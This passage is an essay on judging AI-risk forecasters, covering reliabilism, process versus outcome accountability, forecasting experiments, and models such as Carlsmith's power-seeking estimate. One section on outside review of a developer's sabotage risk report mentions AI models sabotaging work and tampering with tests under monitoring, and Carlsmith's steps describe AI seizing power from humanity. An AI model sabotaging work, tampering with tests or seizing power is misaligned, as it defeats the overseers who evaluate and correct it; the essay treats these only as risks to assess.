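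The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* lists several reliabilist answers. Some reliabilists deny that the victims' beliefs are justified. Others measure a process's reliability in normal worlds, or distinguish a weak kind of justification from a strong one. *Reliability and Two Kinds of Epistemic Justification* similarly distinguishes subjective from objective justification, and argues that the demon doesn't threaten reliabilists because they care only about the objective kind. Lehrer had himself separated *personal* justification, which depends on what a person actually accepts, from a kind that would survive if someone removed all her errors.

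This distinction seems right for judging people. No one should blame the demon's victim for her beliefs, but anyone who knows about the demon shouldn't rely on them.

### Two AI forecasters

Two hypothetical forecasters, Dana and Emil, each answer 40 yes-or-no questions about whether AI will pass some test by a certain date. Dana reads the research, looks up how long similar advances took and talks to people who disagree with her. She gets 14 right. Emil reads only the titles, answers yes every time and gets 30 right.

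Dana did better by responsibilist standards. A reliabilist would tend to trust Emil, since someone tossing a coin would get 30 or more right only about once in 900 attempts. But if most of the answers depend on whether AI progress is fast, Emil may have got most of his right through a single lucky guess about that.

Dana may also have reasoned better than her score suggests. If most of her errors came from one respected but mistaken estimate of how fast computer chips would improve, her reasoning could still be conditionally reliable. If she also had good grounds for accepting the estimate, Goldman could count many of her false forecasts as justified.

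Once Dana sees her results, though, she is like Jones. She has evidence that something is wrong with her method, and if she ignores it she is no longer being careful. When Emil sees his score, he has his first good reason to trust his rule. Frequent results therefore tend to bring reliability and responsibility together, because responsible people abandon methods that keep failing. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe get no such results, so a careful person can use a bad method for decades without being irresponsible.

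### The generality problem

Even Emil's reliability depends on how an observer describes his method. If the method was "predicting that AI will pass a test by the deadline", it was right 75% of the time. If it was "answering yes without reading the question", it would do badly in a tournament like the one in 2022, where many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

Conee and Feldman (1998) argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that this difficulty affects every judgment of reliability. In their example, a woman named Smith looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so only a *type* of process can have a success rate, and Smith's process belongs to many types. She is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, which may be more so. She is also naming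 the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people usually get wrong, although here the obstruction is a pane of glass. A reliabilist has to say which of these types determines whether her belief is justified.

Goldman had seen the problem. He pointed out that a type so narrow that it had only one instance would be either completely reliable or completely unreliable. He thought people ordinarily use broad types, but could not say exactly how they choose them.

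Conee and Feldman require a solution to select types by a general principle, give plausible verdicts, and avoid bringing in a different standard, such as "belief based on adequate evidence", under another name. They argue that everyday categories fail because they are too broad. For example, someone who takes a quick glance at a yard can be sure that there is a tree in it, but not of how many leaves the tree has.

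Narrower categories fail because they can make bad reasoning count as reliable. Suppose a man counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six and gets nine, which he believes is the magic number for elms, so he concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves that look exactly like that, a process defined by that look and that conclusion never goes wrong, and the numerologist would be as well justified as a botanist. Context doesn't solve the problem either, since people who say that Smith knows there is a maple outside usually have no type of process in mind. Conee and Feldman conclude that reliabilism looks "hopeless".

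Michael Bishop argues that some version of this problem affects every plausible theory of justification, not just reliabilism. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disputes this. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, treats much of the issue as an empirical question about how often people agree when they judge how reliable something is. If people mostly agree about cases like Smith's, the problem may matter little in everyday life.

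People don't agree in this way about AI risk. Suppose a forecaster extends the recent trend in AI's programming ability and concludes that AI will kill everyone by 2040. An observer could describe her reasoning in any of these ways.

| Type of reasoning | Its record |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating a trend | Fairly good over a few years; individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat this rule in the 2022 tournament |
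| Forecasting doom | No forecast of human extinction has come true, but nobody would be alive to count one that had |
| Expecting a new technology to transform the world soon | Includes failures such as Moravec's earliest dates for human-level machines and Yudkowsky's fears about nanotechnology |
| Predicting extinction from AI more capable than people | No settled cases |

Her supporters will say that she is extrapolating a trend, and her critics will say that she is forecasting doom. In the maple case, everyone agrees that Smith's belief is justified, so they can reject any type that implies otherwise. People don't agree on a verdict about AI catastrophe, so they can't test a type this way, and whoever chooses the type decides the verdict.

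Skeptics about AI risk face the same difficulty. An observer might describe someone who expects no catastrophe as "assuming that the future will resemble the past", a method that is right in most years but wrong just before every great change. The observer can at least apply the same kind of description to both sides and say how the verdict would differ under another kind.

### The argument for process standards

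The main argument for judging people who talk about AI risk by their habits of thought runs as follows:

1. The outcomes that would settle the largest claims about AI risk are unavailable, and those available so far reveal little about who reasons well.
2. Some habits of thought make people more accurate in areas where researchers can measure accuracy.
3. The same habits make people more accurate about AI risk.
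4. So observers should judge people who make claims about AI risk by whether they have those habits.

This argument for looking at conduct is still reliabilist, because the habits matter only as signs of accuracy. The first premise is largely true, for the same reasons that resolved predictions are weak evidence about forecasters. The second is well supported, although the effects of thinking style are often small.

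The best-known evidence for the second premise is in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. He used a questionnaire to place the experts on a scale between "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, though even they did worse than statistical models. The worst forecasts came from hedgehogs predicting the distant future in their own specialty.

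*Actively open-minded thinking* is the habit of looking for reasons why one might be wrong and weighing them fairly. In *The Role of Actively Open-Minded Thinking in Information Acquisition, Accuracy, and Calibration* (2013), Haran, Ritov and Mellers asked people in three studies to estimate or predict uncertain quantities. Of the traits they measured, which included persistence and enjoyment of hard thinking, only actively open-minded thinking predicted performance. More open-minded people did better because they collected more information before answering.

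Mellers and colleagues tested the link on a larger scale in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), using 743 forecasters and 199 questions about world events. Accuracy correlated at only about 0.1 with scores for actively open-minded thinking, about 0.2 with intelligence test scores, and about 0.5 with how often people updated their forecasts. If the measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.1 means that the more open-minded of two randomly chosen forecasters will be more accurate about 53% of the time, while the one who updates more often will be more accurate about 67% of the time.

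These correlations don't prove that the habits cause the accuracy, since people who update often may care more or have more time. A training experiment is better evidence of a cause. Chang and colleagues reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with untrained forecasters, in each of four yearly tournaments. The second premise is therefore true of at least some habits, on questions that mostly resolve within about a year.

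### Whether the benefit carries over to AI risk

The third premise is much weaker, because the habits may work for reasons that don't apply to AI risk. Open-minded people did better in the 2013 studies because they gathered more information, which helps only if the information is a guide to the answer. Election forecasters can find polls, but someone forecasting whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 can read hundreds of arguments without finding any similar cases to count.

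Frequent updating is the habit most strongly linked to accuracy, but its benefit is even less likely to carry over fully to forecasts about AI risk, where it may be one of the least useful habits. As a question's deadline approaches, news usually makes the answer clearer, so people who follow the news and revise their forecasts gain an advantage. But a forecaster who every week revises her estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 may only be reacting to the tone of that week's articles.

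Some habits of good forecasters could do harm by leading people to underestimate an unprecedented catastrophe. Foxes distrust dramatic theories, and people trained in forecasting learn to start from how often similar events have happened. This caution works well on most questions because most things change slowly. It may also protect people from a bad argument for doom, since most dramatic predictions are false. We can't tell from forecasters' records on ordinary questions whether this protection outweighs the risk of underestimating a real catastrophe.

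The little direct evidence is mostly discouraging. If the habits carried over well, superforecasters should have had an advantage on AI, but in the 2022 tournament they underestimated its progress more than the experts did. The tournament also found almost no correlation between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk, which doesn't support the premise either, though neither result is conclusive.

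The generality problem applies here too. "Forecasting with an open mind" has a good record over months, but "forecasting an unprecedented event decades ahead with an open mind" has almost no record. Accepting the third premise means treating these as the same type of process, which the tournament results don't justify.

Part of the premise still holds, because the value of some reasoning habits can be seen without a track record. A forecaster who gives human extinction a 12% chance by 2050 and an 8% chance by 2100 has made a mistake, since extinction by 2050 would also be extinction by 2100. Checking for such contradictions helps on any subject, and so does checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises. But two people can pass both checks and still put the risk at 1% and 50%. So the argument gives observers good reason to mark down people who make such errors, but much weaker reason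 to rank those who don't.

### Credit for conduct

Responsibilists can accept all this and still defend process standards, because they don't value good conduct only as a sign of accuracy. Code gives the example of a contraceptive drug that its makers have tested on many women but not for long enough. She thinks nobody can responsibly call it safe yet, and that verdict doesn't depend on whether the drug later proves harmless. Similarly, an AI company that claims without testing that its new model cannot help anyone build a weapon has acted irresponsibly, even if the claim is true.

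A reliabilist can object that the company had a duty to test only because tests tend to reveal dangers. If the company had consulted an astrologer instead, nobody would give it credit for being thorough. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks effort alone deserves credit. But Lehrer and Cohen's account suggests an answer, that people need good reason to think their method is reliable, not proof. If the company's engineers had good reason to trust a test, they deserve credit for using it even if it missed a danger.

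Judging people by whether they acted responsibly works best for assigning credit and blame, since it requires only what they could have done at the time. It is much less useful to someone deciding what to believe. If two forecasters both investigate carefully, and one puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% and the other at 60%, both deserve credit for their conduct, but a government official choosing a policy still doesn't know which number to use.

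## Holding people to account for process or for outcome

An official who can't tell which of two careful forecasters to believe may still get better forecasts from both, because people reason differently when they expect to answer for their judgments. Under *process accountability*, people must answer to others for how they reached a judgment. A forecaster might have to defend her sources and assumptions to a panel, for example. Under *outcome accountability*, people must answer for whether the judgment proved accurate, so she would only have to show her Brier scores, the squared errors of her forecasts.

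### The laboratory case for process accountability

Most early experiments favored process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews studies in which people who had to justify their methods searched for information more thoroughly and paid closer attention to it. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that such people also gave better-calibrated probabilities, and a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock also favored process accountability.

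The best-known experiment, Simonson and Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), compared several ways of getting decision makers to respond to evidence that a project was losing money. Judging them by their process instead of their results was among the three most effective. A manager whose bosses judge only results may keep spending on a failing project, hoping that a late success will excuse the early losses. If her bosses judge her reasoning, she can stop without disgrace, provided the original decision was sensible.

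Psychologists have offered two main explanations for such findings. One is that having to answer for results may make people so anxious that their thinking turns rigid, while those judged on their methods know they are safe if they use defensible ones. The other is that process accountability directs attention to how to make a good decision. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which tells him what people want but not how to do it.

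Later studies weakened the case. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to replicate Simonson and Staw's experiment, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as a failure. The team followed the original materials as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They still found none when they tried again with more people and a stronger form of accountability. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* also reports the null result stated in its title.

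The benefit of process accountability may depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found in three studies that process accountability consistently improved judgments when each clue could be weighed separately. This advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Judging how dangerous an AI system is seems closer to the complex kind, because a model's skill at deception, for example, matters much more if it can also act without supervision.

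Patil and colleagues point out two further problems with the early experiments. The first is that people under process accountability usually didn't know which methods their judges approved of, so their safest course was to think broadly and prepare for any objection. But employees normally know what their organization regards as good procedure, so they can satisfy it by following that procedure, even if it's a poor one.

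The other problem is that the experimenters may have treated the two groups with different degrees of respect. People under process accountability typically expected an interview about their thinking, while many of those under outcome accountability got only a grade or a bonus. Small changes in wording can also alter how people take a request to explain their thinking. For example, "Help us to understand why you see things as you do" is friendlier than an order to justify one's views. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may therefore have come from people feeling respected.

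In an interview with the journalist Beck (2017), Tetlock said that for accountability to help, people must respect the audience they will answer to, not know its views, and not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done. When people know what the audience thinks, many shift toward its opinion, sometimes without noticing.

These conditions are hard to meet in disputes about AI risk. A researcher who posts a forecast on LessWrong knows roughly what her readers believe, and if she has posted forecasts before, she has a position to defend. Different audiences also expect different kinds of reasoning. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agencies, describes research staff whose supervisors favor numbers and creative staff whose supervisors favor empathy and personal judgment. When both have to justify themselves, each may rely more on its own department's way of deciding,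 which makes agreement harder. Similarly, asking an economist and a machine-learning engineer to defend their estimates of AI risk might make each rely more on their own field's methods.

### A ten-month test with 1,850 forecasters

Laboratory sessions are usually too short for people to learn from their results. The Good Judgment Project ran a much longer experiment, from August 2014 to June 2015, during the fourth year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by the research agency of the American intelligence services. It recruited 1,850 people, 94% of whom had completed four years of higher education. They could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether any European Union country would report a case of Ebola before June, and revise their forecasts until each question closed.

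Everyone took a 90-minute course on forecasting, which taught them, for example, to find out how often similar events had happened and to review their past mistakes. The researchers then assigned people at random to one of three arrangements:

- **Outcome accountability:** only accuracy counted. Forecasters received a Brier score whenever one of their questions resolved, about three times a month.
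- **Process accountability:** only the quality of the forecasting process counted. Forecasters received a process score each month, and the researchers promised that bad luck on a question would not lower it.
- **Hybrid accountability:** accuracy and process counted equally, and forecasters received both scores.

The process score ran from 0 to 100. For half of it, the researchers used the four behaviors that best predicted accuracy in three years of earlier tournament data: the number of forecasts a person made per question, links she put in her written justifications, news stories she opened on the site, and substantial comments she wrote. Forecasters knew roughly how this half worked but not which behaviors counted, so they couldn't easily inflate their scores.

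The other half came from fellow forecasters. About eleven trained raters read each justification and scored it from 1 to 5 for how useful it was and how well it applied the course. They did not know who wrote it or what probability the writer had given.

This process standard was much better than any we have for people who reason about AI risk. The researchers had tested half of it against accuracy and hidden its details from the people being judged. Readers who could not see the writer's probability graded the other half. The process group still made the least accurate forecasts.

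| Group | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Outcome accountability | 0.28 |
| Hybrid accountability | 0.30 |
| Process accountability | 0.33 |

For comparison, a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.5. The difference between process and outcome accountability was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Among individual forecasters, the difference was even smaller, and it disappeared under a different measure of error. Members of the hybrid group did about as well as people held accountable only for outcomes.

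Individual forecasters held accountable for process were about as accurate as those held accountable for outcome on questions that opened early in the season, but those held accountable for outcome were more accurate on later questions. The two groups' average forecasts also moved apart as each question approached its deadline.

It is not clear why process accountability did worse. In all three groups, people who reported using more of the course's guidelines made more accurate forecasts, and the process group had the strongest incentive to use them. Reported use was no weaker a sign of accuracy in that group than in the others, which suggests that its members weren't claiming to use guidelines merely to raise their scores. The researchers suggest that people who must follow good practice are slower to notice when it isn't working, while those who answer only for results are free to experiment.

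Process accountability did help people share what they knew. When other forecasters read a justification from the process group, they revised their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for justifications from the hybrid group and 8.2% for those from the outcome group. Across all groups, 85% of these revisions were improvements. The process group's justifications were therefore more persuasive, but each revision improved accuracy by about the same amount, whichever group had written the justification.

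The experiment also included people who were not held accountable for their forecasts, and their average forecast scored 0.41, far worse than any other group's. This comparison is much weaker because the researchers did not assign people to this group at random. They recruited them separately, through press coverage of earlier tournaments, and gave them no training. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the difference, since forecasters under outcome accountability did equally well with and without training in a side comparison. But the people recruited separately may have differed from the other forecasters in other ways.

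The researchers tested only one version of each arrangement. Forecasters in the process group had to wait months for the raters' half of their score, and they might have improved more with advice on each guideline. A published copy of the letter explaining their score begins with a statement, apparently included by mistake, that the researchers will judge them on accuracy. If the forecasters received that wording, some may have tried to maximize accuracy, which would have reduced the measured gap between the groups.

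### Why the result may not apply to AI risk

One could conclude from this experiment that people who forecast AI catastrophes should answer for their accuracy and not for their reasoning. But the outcome group probably did better because its members learned from results:

1. Individuals under outcome accountability had no advantage on the early questions and gained one later.
2. If the prospect of an accuracy score had simply made them try harder, the advantage should have appeared at once.
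3. So most of it probably came from feedback, which showed them which of their methods worked.
4. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe get almost no feedback of this kind.
5. So the experiment gives little reason to expect outcome accountability to improve their forecasts.

The third step is the least certain, since people might also try harder as a season goes on and rankings become clearer. The fourth is hard to dispute. A forecaster in the experiment saw about thirty of her questions resolve in ten months, while participants in the 2022 tournament saw 38 resolve in about three years, and few of those had much to do with catastrophe. Someone who forecasts extinction by 2100 is always where the experiment's forecasters were at the start of the season, when the two kinds of accountability worked about equally well.

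The experiment does not show that process accountability is good for forecasts about AI risk either. Its designers could use three years of results to test which behaviors to reward. Nobody can do this for forecasts of AI catastrophe, so a process score for those forecasts would have to be based on behaviors that worked on other questions, such as frequent updating, or on behaviors that merely seem sensible.

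### Scoring forecasts without waiting for the answer

One substitute for feedback from events is to reward forecasters for guessing what others will say, as the 2022 tournament did. The reasoning behind such schemes is roughly this:

1. A forecaster earns points for guessing the typical answer of a panel that she cannot contact.
2. The panel's members are skilled and are trying to work out the truth.
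3. So her best guess at the panel's answer is usually her own best estimate of the truth.
4. So the scheme rewards her for working out the truth, and can do so within days.

The third step fails when she has evidence that the panel lacks, or accepts an argument that it rejects. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster thought AI had a 30% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but correctly guessed that superforecasters would say 2.3%. If her penalty was the squared distance from the panel's number, reporting 30% would have given her a penalty of (0.30 − 0.023)², or about 0.08, and reporting 2.3% would have given her none. An AI did reach the gold-medal standard. Under the Brier rule, where lower scores are better, 30% then scores 0.98 and 2.3% scores 1.91, so the scheme would have rewarded her for giving the worse forecast.

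This weakness matters most for forecasts about unprecedented events, where someone with an unpopular view may be the only person who is right. The scheme is safer to use for testing whether forecasters understand one another's views than for measuring their accuracy.

Peer ratings of written reasoning are another substitute. In the Good Judgment Project's experiment, forecasters whose justifications got higher ratings for usefulness tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.27. If both measures follow a bell curve, the better-rated of two randomly chosen forecasters would be the more accurate about 59% of the time, so the ratings are not a strong basis for choosing whom to believe.

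The raters were also impressed by things that people can easily supply. They gave higher marks to longer justifications, and to those whose writers reported using more of the course's guidelines. Once the researchers took these two features into account, the higher ratings of the process and hybrid groups mostly disappeared. Raters who reward length on questions about Ebola, where events will soon expose bad forecasts, may well do the same on questions about AI, where events won't. (Whether people can imitate other signs of rigor is a separate matter.)

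A third option is to score people on questions about AI that resolve soon. This gives them feedback, but accuracy on the short-range questions in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to how much long-run risk people forecast. Practice on such questions might still teach people to be less overconfident, as long as nobody treats the scores as a ranking of people's views on extinction.

### Intelligence agencies and the cycle of blame

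Organizations face the same choice when they decide what to hold their staff to account for, often just after something has gone wrong. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers describe how critics blamed American intelligence agencies after the attacks of September 11, 2001 for missing connections between pieces of evidence, then blamed the agencies for seeing too many connections after American forces found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Tetlock and Mellers call this alternation "accountability ping-pong".

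An agency can respond to such blame by changing how much evidence it requires before it warns, without getting better at its job. Suppose its analysts examine 100 real threats and 100 harmless cases. The evidence looks more alarming on average for the real threats, but the two sets overlap. If each set follows a bell curve and the peaks are one standard deviation apart, the analysts will get results like those in the first two rows of the table. The third row shows what would happen if better methods moved the peaks two standard deviations apart.

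| | Real threats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts warn on weak evidence | 84 | 50 |
| The same analysts demand strong evidence | 50 | 16 |
| Analysts with better methods | 84 | 16 |

After missing an attack, the agency moves from the second row to the first, and its critics see that it catches more threats. Then a false alarm leads to a disaster, and the agency moves back to the second row. Getting to the third row requires finding out which methods work, and agencies have little reason to invest in that if critics judge them by their latest mistake.

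Blame of this kind also shifts with events. After 2001, reformers wanted agencies to share more information and criticized the Central Intelligence Agency for staying off a shared network. In 2010, a soldier in Iraq copied thousands of confidential documents from that network and passed them to WikiLeaks, and the agency's refusal to join then looked wise.

Analysts can protect themselves from blame by being vague. Tetlock and Mellers invent a typical example, in which an analyst writes that North Korea will "quite likely" continue its policy of threats, but that a change of leader raises the possibility of sharp shifts toward either confrontation or conciliation. The analyst could claim to have predicted almost anything that happened next. Readers can't learn much from such a forecast, since they might take a phrase like "quite possible" to mean a 10% chance or a 70% chance. People who write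 that AI "could" cause a catastrophe are protected in the same way.

The agencies' official remedy was largely to hold analysts to account for their process. A 2007 directive required analysts to describe how reliable their sources were, express their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, argue logically and explain any change of view. It also called for accurate judgments, with the caveat that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish. These rules resemble the four procedural standards for people who reason about AI risk, and many people would probably approve of both.

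But Tetlock and Mellers describe the agencies' faith in such rules as a massive bet that nobody had checked. Managers had rated analysts' reasoning for years, so the agencies could have tested whether highly rated analysts were more accurate. The ratings might instead have measured how far managers agreed with an analyst's conclusions. Observers who trust someone on AI risk because that person publishes models or says what would change their mind are making a similar bet, but without many resolved forecasts to test it against.

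*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) sets out the case against each kind of accountability. Process rules can turn into rituals, with analysts putting more effort into looking rigorous than into understanding the world. Outcome accountability encourages people to manipulate the measure. When the food company Heinz paid its division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, some managers shifted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. Analysts whose pay depended on accuracy could similarly volunteer for easy questions, insist that a failed forecast was "just off on timing", or copy the consensus, because an employer can't fire everyone who made the same mistake.

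It can also be unclear what counts as accurate. Tetlock and Mellers ask how to grade an expert who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years but not within five. It broke up in three, so she was wrong about the timing but much closer than most of her colleagues. Forecasters who expected powerful AI in the 2040s and now expect it in the 2030s may one day be hard to grade for the same reason.

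Many organizations therefore hold people to account for both process and outcome. In finance, some firms limit the risks that traders may take and reward them for the profits they make within those limits. A trader who breaks the limits can lose his job even if he makes a fortune. The best evidence that combining the two can work comes from the Good Judgment Project's experiment, in which the hybrid group was about as accurate as those who answered only for outcomes and nearly as persuasive as those who answered only for process. An organization that forecasts AI risk could similarly score its staff on questions that resolve within a year and, for other questions, require written reasons that outsiders can examine.

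### Outside review of AI developers' risk reports

Outsiders have begun to hold AI developers to account for process too, by reviewing reports in which a company argues that the risk from its models is acceptably low. The reviewers can't wait for a catastrophe to test the argument, so they examine the evidence and reasoning. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the danger that its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, might sabotage people's work. The report concluded that the risk of Opus 4's own misaligned actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. The research organization METR reviewed the report and agreed with its overall assessment of the risk, but doubted some of the arguments and evidence and suggested improvements.

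METR's doubts about some of the arguments may be more useful than its agreement, because readers who know which arguments it found weak can check whether the conclusion depends on them. They learn little about the strength of the case from the agreement alone. Process accountability had a similar benefit in the forecasting experiment, where having to explain themselves led people to write things that others could use.

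This review did not fully meet Tetlock's conditions, though. METR publishes much of its thinking about AI risk, so a company can anticipate what METR will look for. Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 4 in May, five months before the report came out, so it already had a decision to defend. A review that finishes before a company decides whether to release a model would avoid the second problem, as long as the company is still willing to change its plans.

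A developer and a reviewer such as METR could also add some accountability for outcomes by separately recording forecasts that will soon resolve, such as how often monitoring will catch the model tampering with tests in the next six months. If METR's forecasts were consistently better than the developer's, readers would have a reason to give METR's doubts more weight. The forecasts would not directly measure the chance of a catastrophe, because a model that seldom tampers with tests might still do something much worse in an untested situation.

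## Explicit quantitative models and tacit judgment

METR could find weak steps in Anthropic's argument because the company had written it down. Readers can inspect a forecast in the same way if it comes from an *explicit model*, which has written assumptions and numbers. Much of what people believe about AI risk is harder to check. A *tacit judgment* is a forecast whose grounds the forecaster cannot fully state, like the commenter's 30% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

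In a LessWrong dispute about AI forecasts, a defender of tacit judgment retold an old story about a retired engineer whose former employer calls him in to fix a machine that keeps failing. He watches it for an hour and puts a chalk mark on one plate, and the younger engineers find the fault behind it. When the company objects to his $500 bill and asks for a breakdown, he charges $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. On this view, the equations and graphs in a long report are like the chalk mark, and most of the value comes from the judgment behind them.

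People who want forecasters to publish models argue that a model may be more accurate than unaided judgment, more open to criticism because readers can see each assumption, and easier to correct because anyone can change one number and recalculate. These merits don't always occur together. The engineer was accurate, although his colleagues could not have checked his reasoning before they unscrewed the plate, and a published model can be wrong by decades even if it is easy to check.

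### Formulas against experts

The evidence on accuracy comes mainly from psychology and medicine. *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the psychologist Paul Meehl, reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained people with simple formulas at predicting the same things, such as which prisoners would break parole. The people did better in at most one study. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

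Even very crude formulas can predict well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared ways of predicting how faculty at the University of Oregon would rate their graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings correlated only 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the applicant's college reached 0.48. Formulas with random weights, set so that better grades and scores always counted in an applicant's favor, averaged 0.39.

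Dawes thought that people are good at choosing which facts matter and bad at combining them consistently. This gives some support to models of AI risk, in which a person supplies the inputs and arithmetic combines them. But many of these inputs are tacit judgments, whereas his were measurements. Also, his formulas only had to rank students, which is easier than producing a date or a probability. A weighted sum ranks people in much the same order even if the weights are somewhat wrong, but a model of AI risk often multiplies numbers or compounds a growth rate, so one wrong number can change the answer a great deal.

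Some experts do have intuitions worth trusting. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the rapid decisions of fire commanders, set out two conditions for such intuitions in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The environment must be regular enough for its cues to help predict what comes next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The paper also lists conditions for relying on a formula, including a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. The table applies the main conditions to two kinds of question about AI.

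| Condition | AI's score on a test next year | An AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition: a regular environment | Partly, since progress has often followed trends | Unknown |
| Intuition: prompt feedback | Yes | No |
| Formulas: a body of similar cases | Some, from earlier AI systems | None |
| Formulas: a measurable outcome | Yes | Only when it is too late to improve the formula |
| Formulas: stable circumstances | Doubtful | Doubtful |

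Forecasts of catastrophe don't meet the conditions for trusting either explicit models or tacit judgment. An AI researcher may have excellent intuitions about whether a training run will work, because she finds out within days or weeks, but poor ones about human extinction. Kahneman and Klein warn that experts often don't notice where their skill ends, and that their confidence is a poor guide to it.

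The evidence for simple models is stronger when they forecast the near future. In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters failed to beat a rule that extended current trends. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation of AI risk multiplies six probabilities. It comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith estimated the chance of each step happening by 2070, assuming all the earlier steps had happened. The last column raises each of his first five estimates by ten percentage points.

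| Step | Carlsmith | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that makes and carries out plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 50% |
| Some AI systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% |
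| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 12%** |

The calculations are

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 0.120

Lowering the same five numbers by ten points gives about 1.8%. Hardly anyone could show that 65% is a better estimate than 55% or 75% for the first step, yet changes of that size across the steps move the result from under 2% to 12%. In a short note added in May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not say there which steps had changed, so readers could not tell why he had become more worried.

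Some critics think that calculations of this form are biased toward low answers. Yudkowsky calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A forecaster who divides an event into many steps has to give each one a probability.
2. People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%.
3. They also forget how different the world would be if the earlier steps had already happened, which often makes the later ones more likely.
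4. They leave out other routes to the same event.
5. Each of these errors lowers the product, so a long product will tend to be too low.

A common example is an article from August 2015 in which the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of clearing each one gave Trump about a 2% chance of being nominated. Trump won the nomination, but that alone doesn't make the estimate a bad one. A better criticism, which could have been made at the time, is that a candidate who had cleared the first three hurdles would be much stronger than Trump had seemed in August, so 50% was probably too low for the rest.

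The reply is that multiplication itself introduces no bias. If each number is conditional on the earlier steps, as Carlsmith defined his to be, the product is the probability of all six. A forecaster who gives a single overall number still has to take the same steps into account, and nobody can see how she did it. People who don't divide an event into steps can instead overestimate its probability, because a vivid, detailed story may seem more probable than its parts allow.

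A forecaster can test for the bias by grouping the steps. Carlsmith's first two numbers imply a 52% chance that people will have both the means and the motive to build such AI by 2070. The other four imply a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do. Someone who accepted every step but would have said 30% when asked that second question directly has found an inconsistency, and can look for the step that caused it. (The outside reviewers whom Open Philanthropy invited gave their own numbers for the six steps, which made disagreements easier to locate.)

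The error in a product also depends on whether the mistakes in its inputs have a common cause. Suppose a forecaster multiplies five inputs, each wrong by a factor of 1.2. If the errors go in random directions, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If they all go in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of about 2.5. General pessimism or optimism about AI could easily push every input the same way.

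### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when powerful AI would arrive went wrong partly because several errors pushed it in the same direction. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that Open Philanthropy asked her in 2020 for a report on when AI would reach human level, because its funding decisions depended on the answer. Moravec had asked when computers would be powerful enough to run something like a brain, but Cotra asked when someone could afford to *train* an AI of that ability, which takes far more computing power.

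Her model had four main inputs:

- how much computing it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020
- how fast computing would get cheaper
- how much more companies would spend on it
- how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed.

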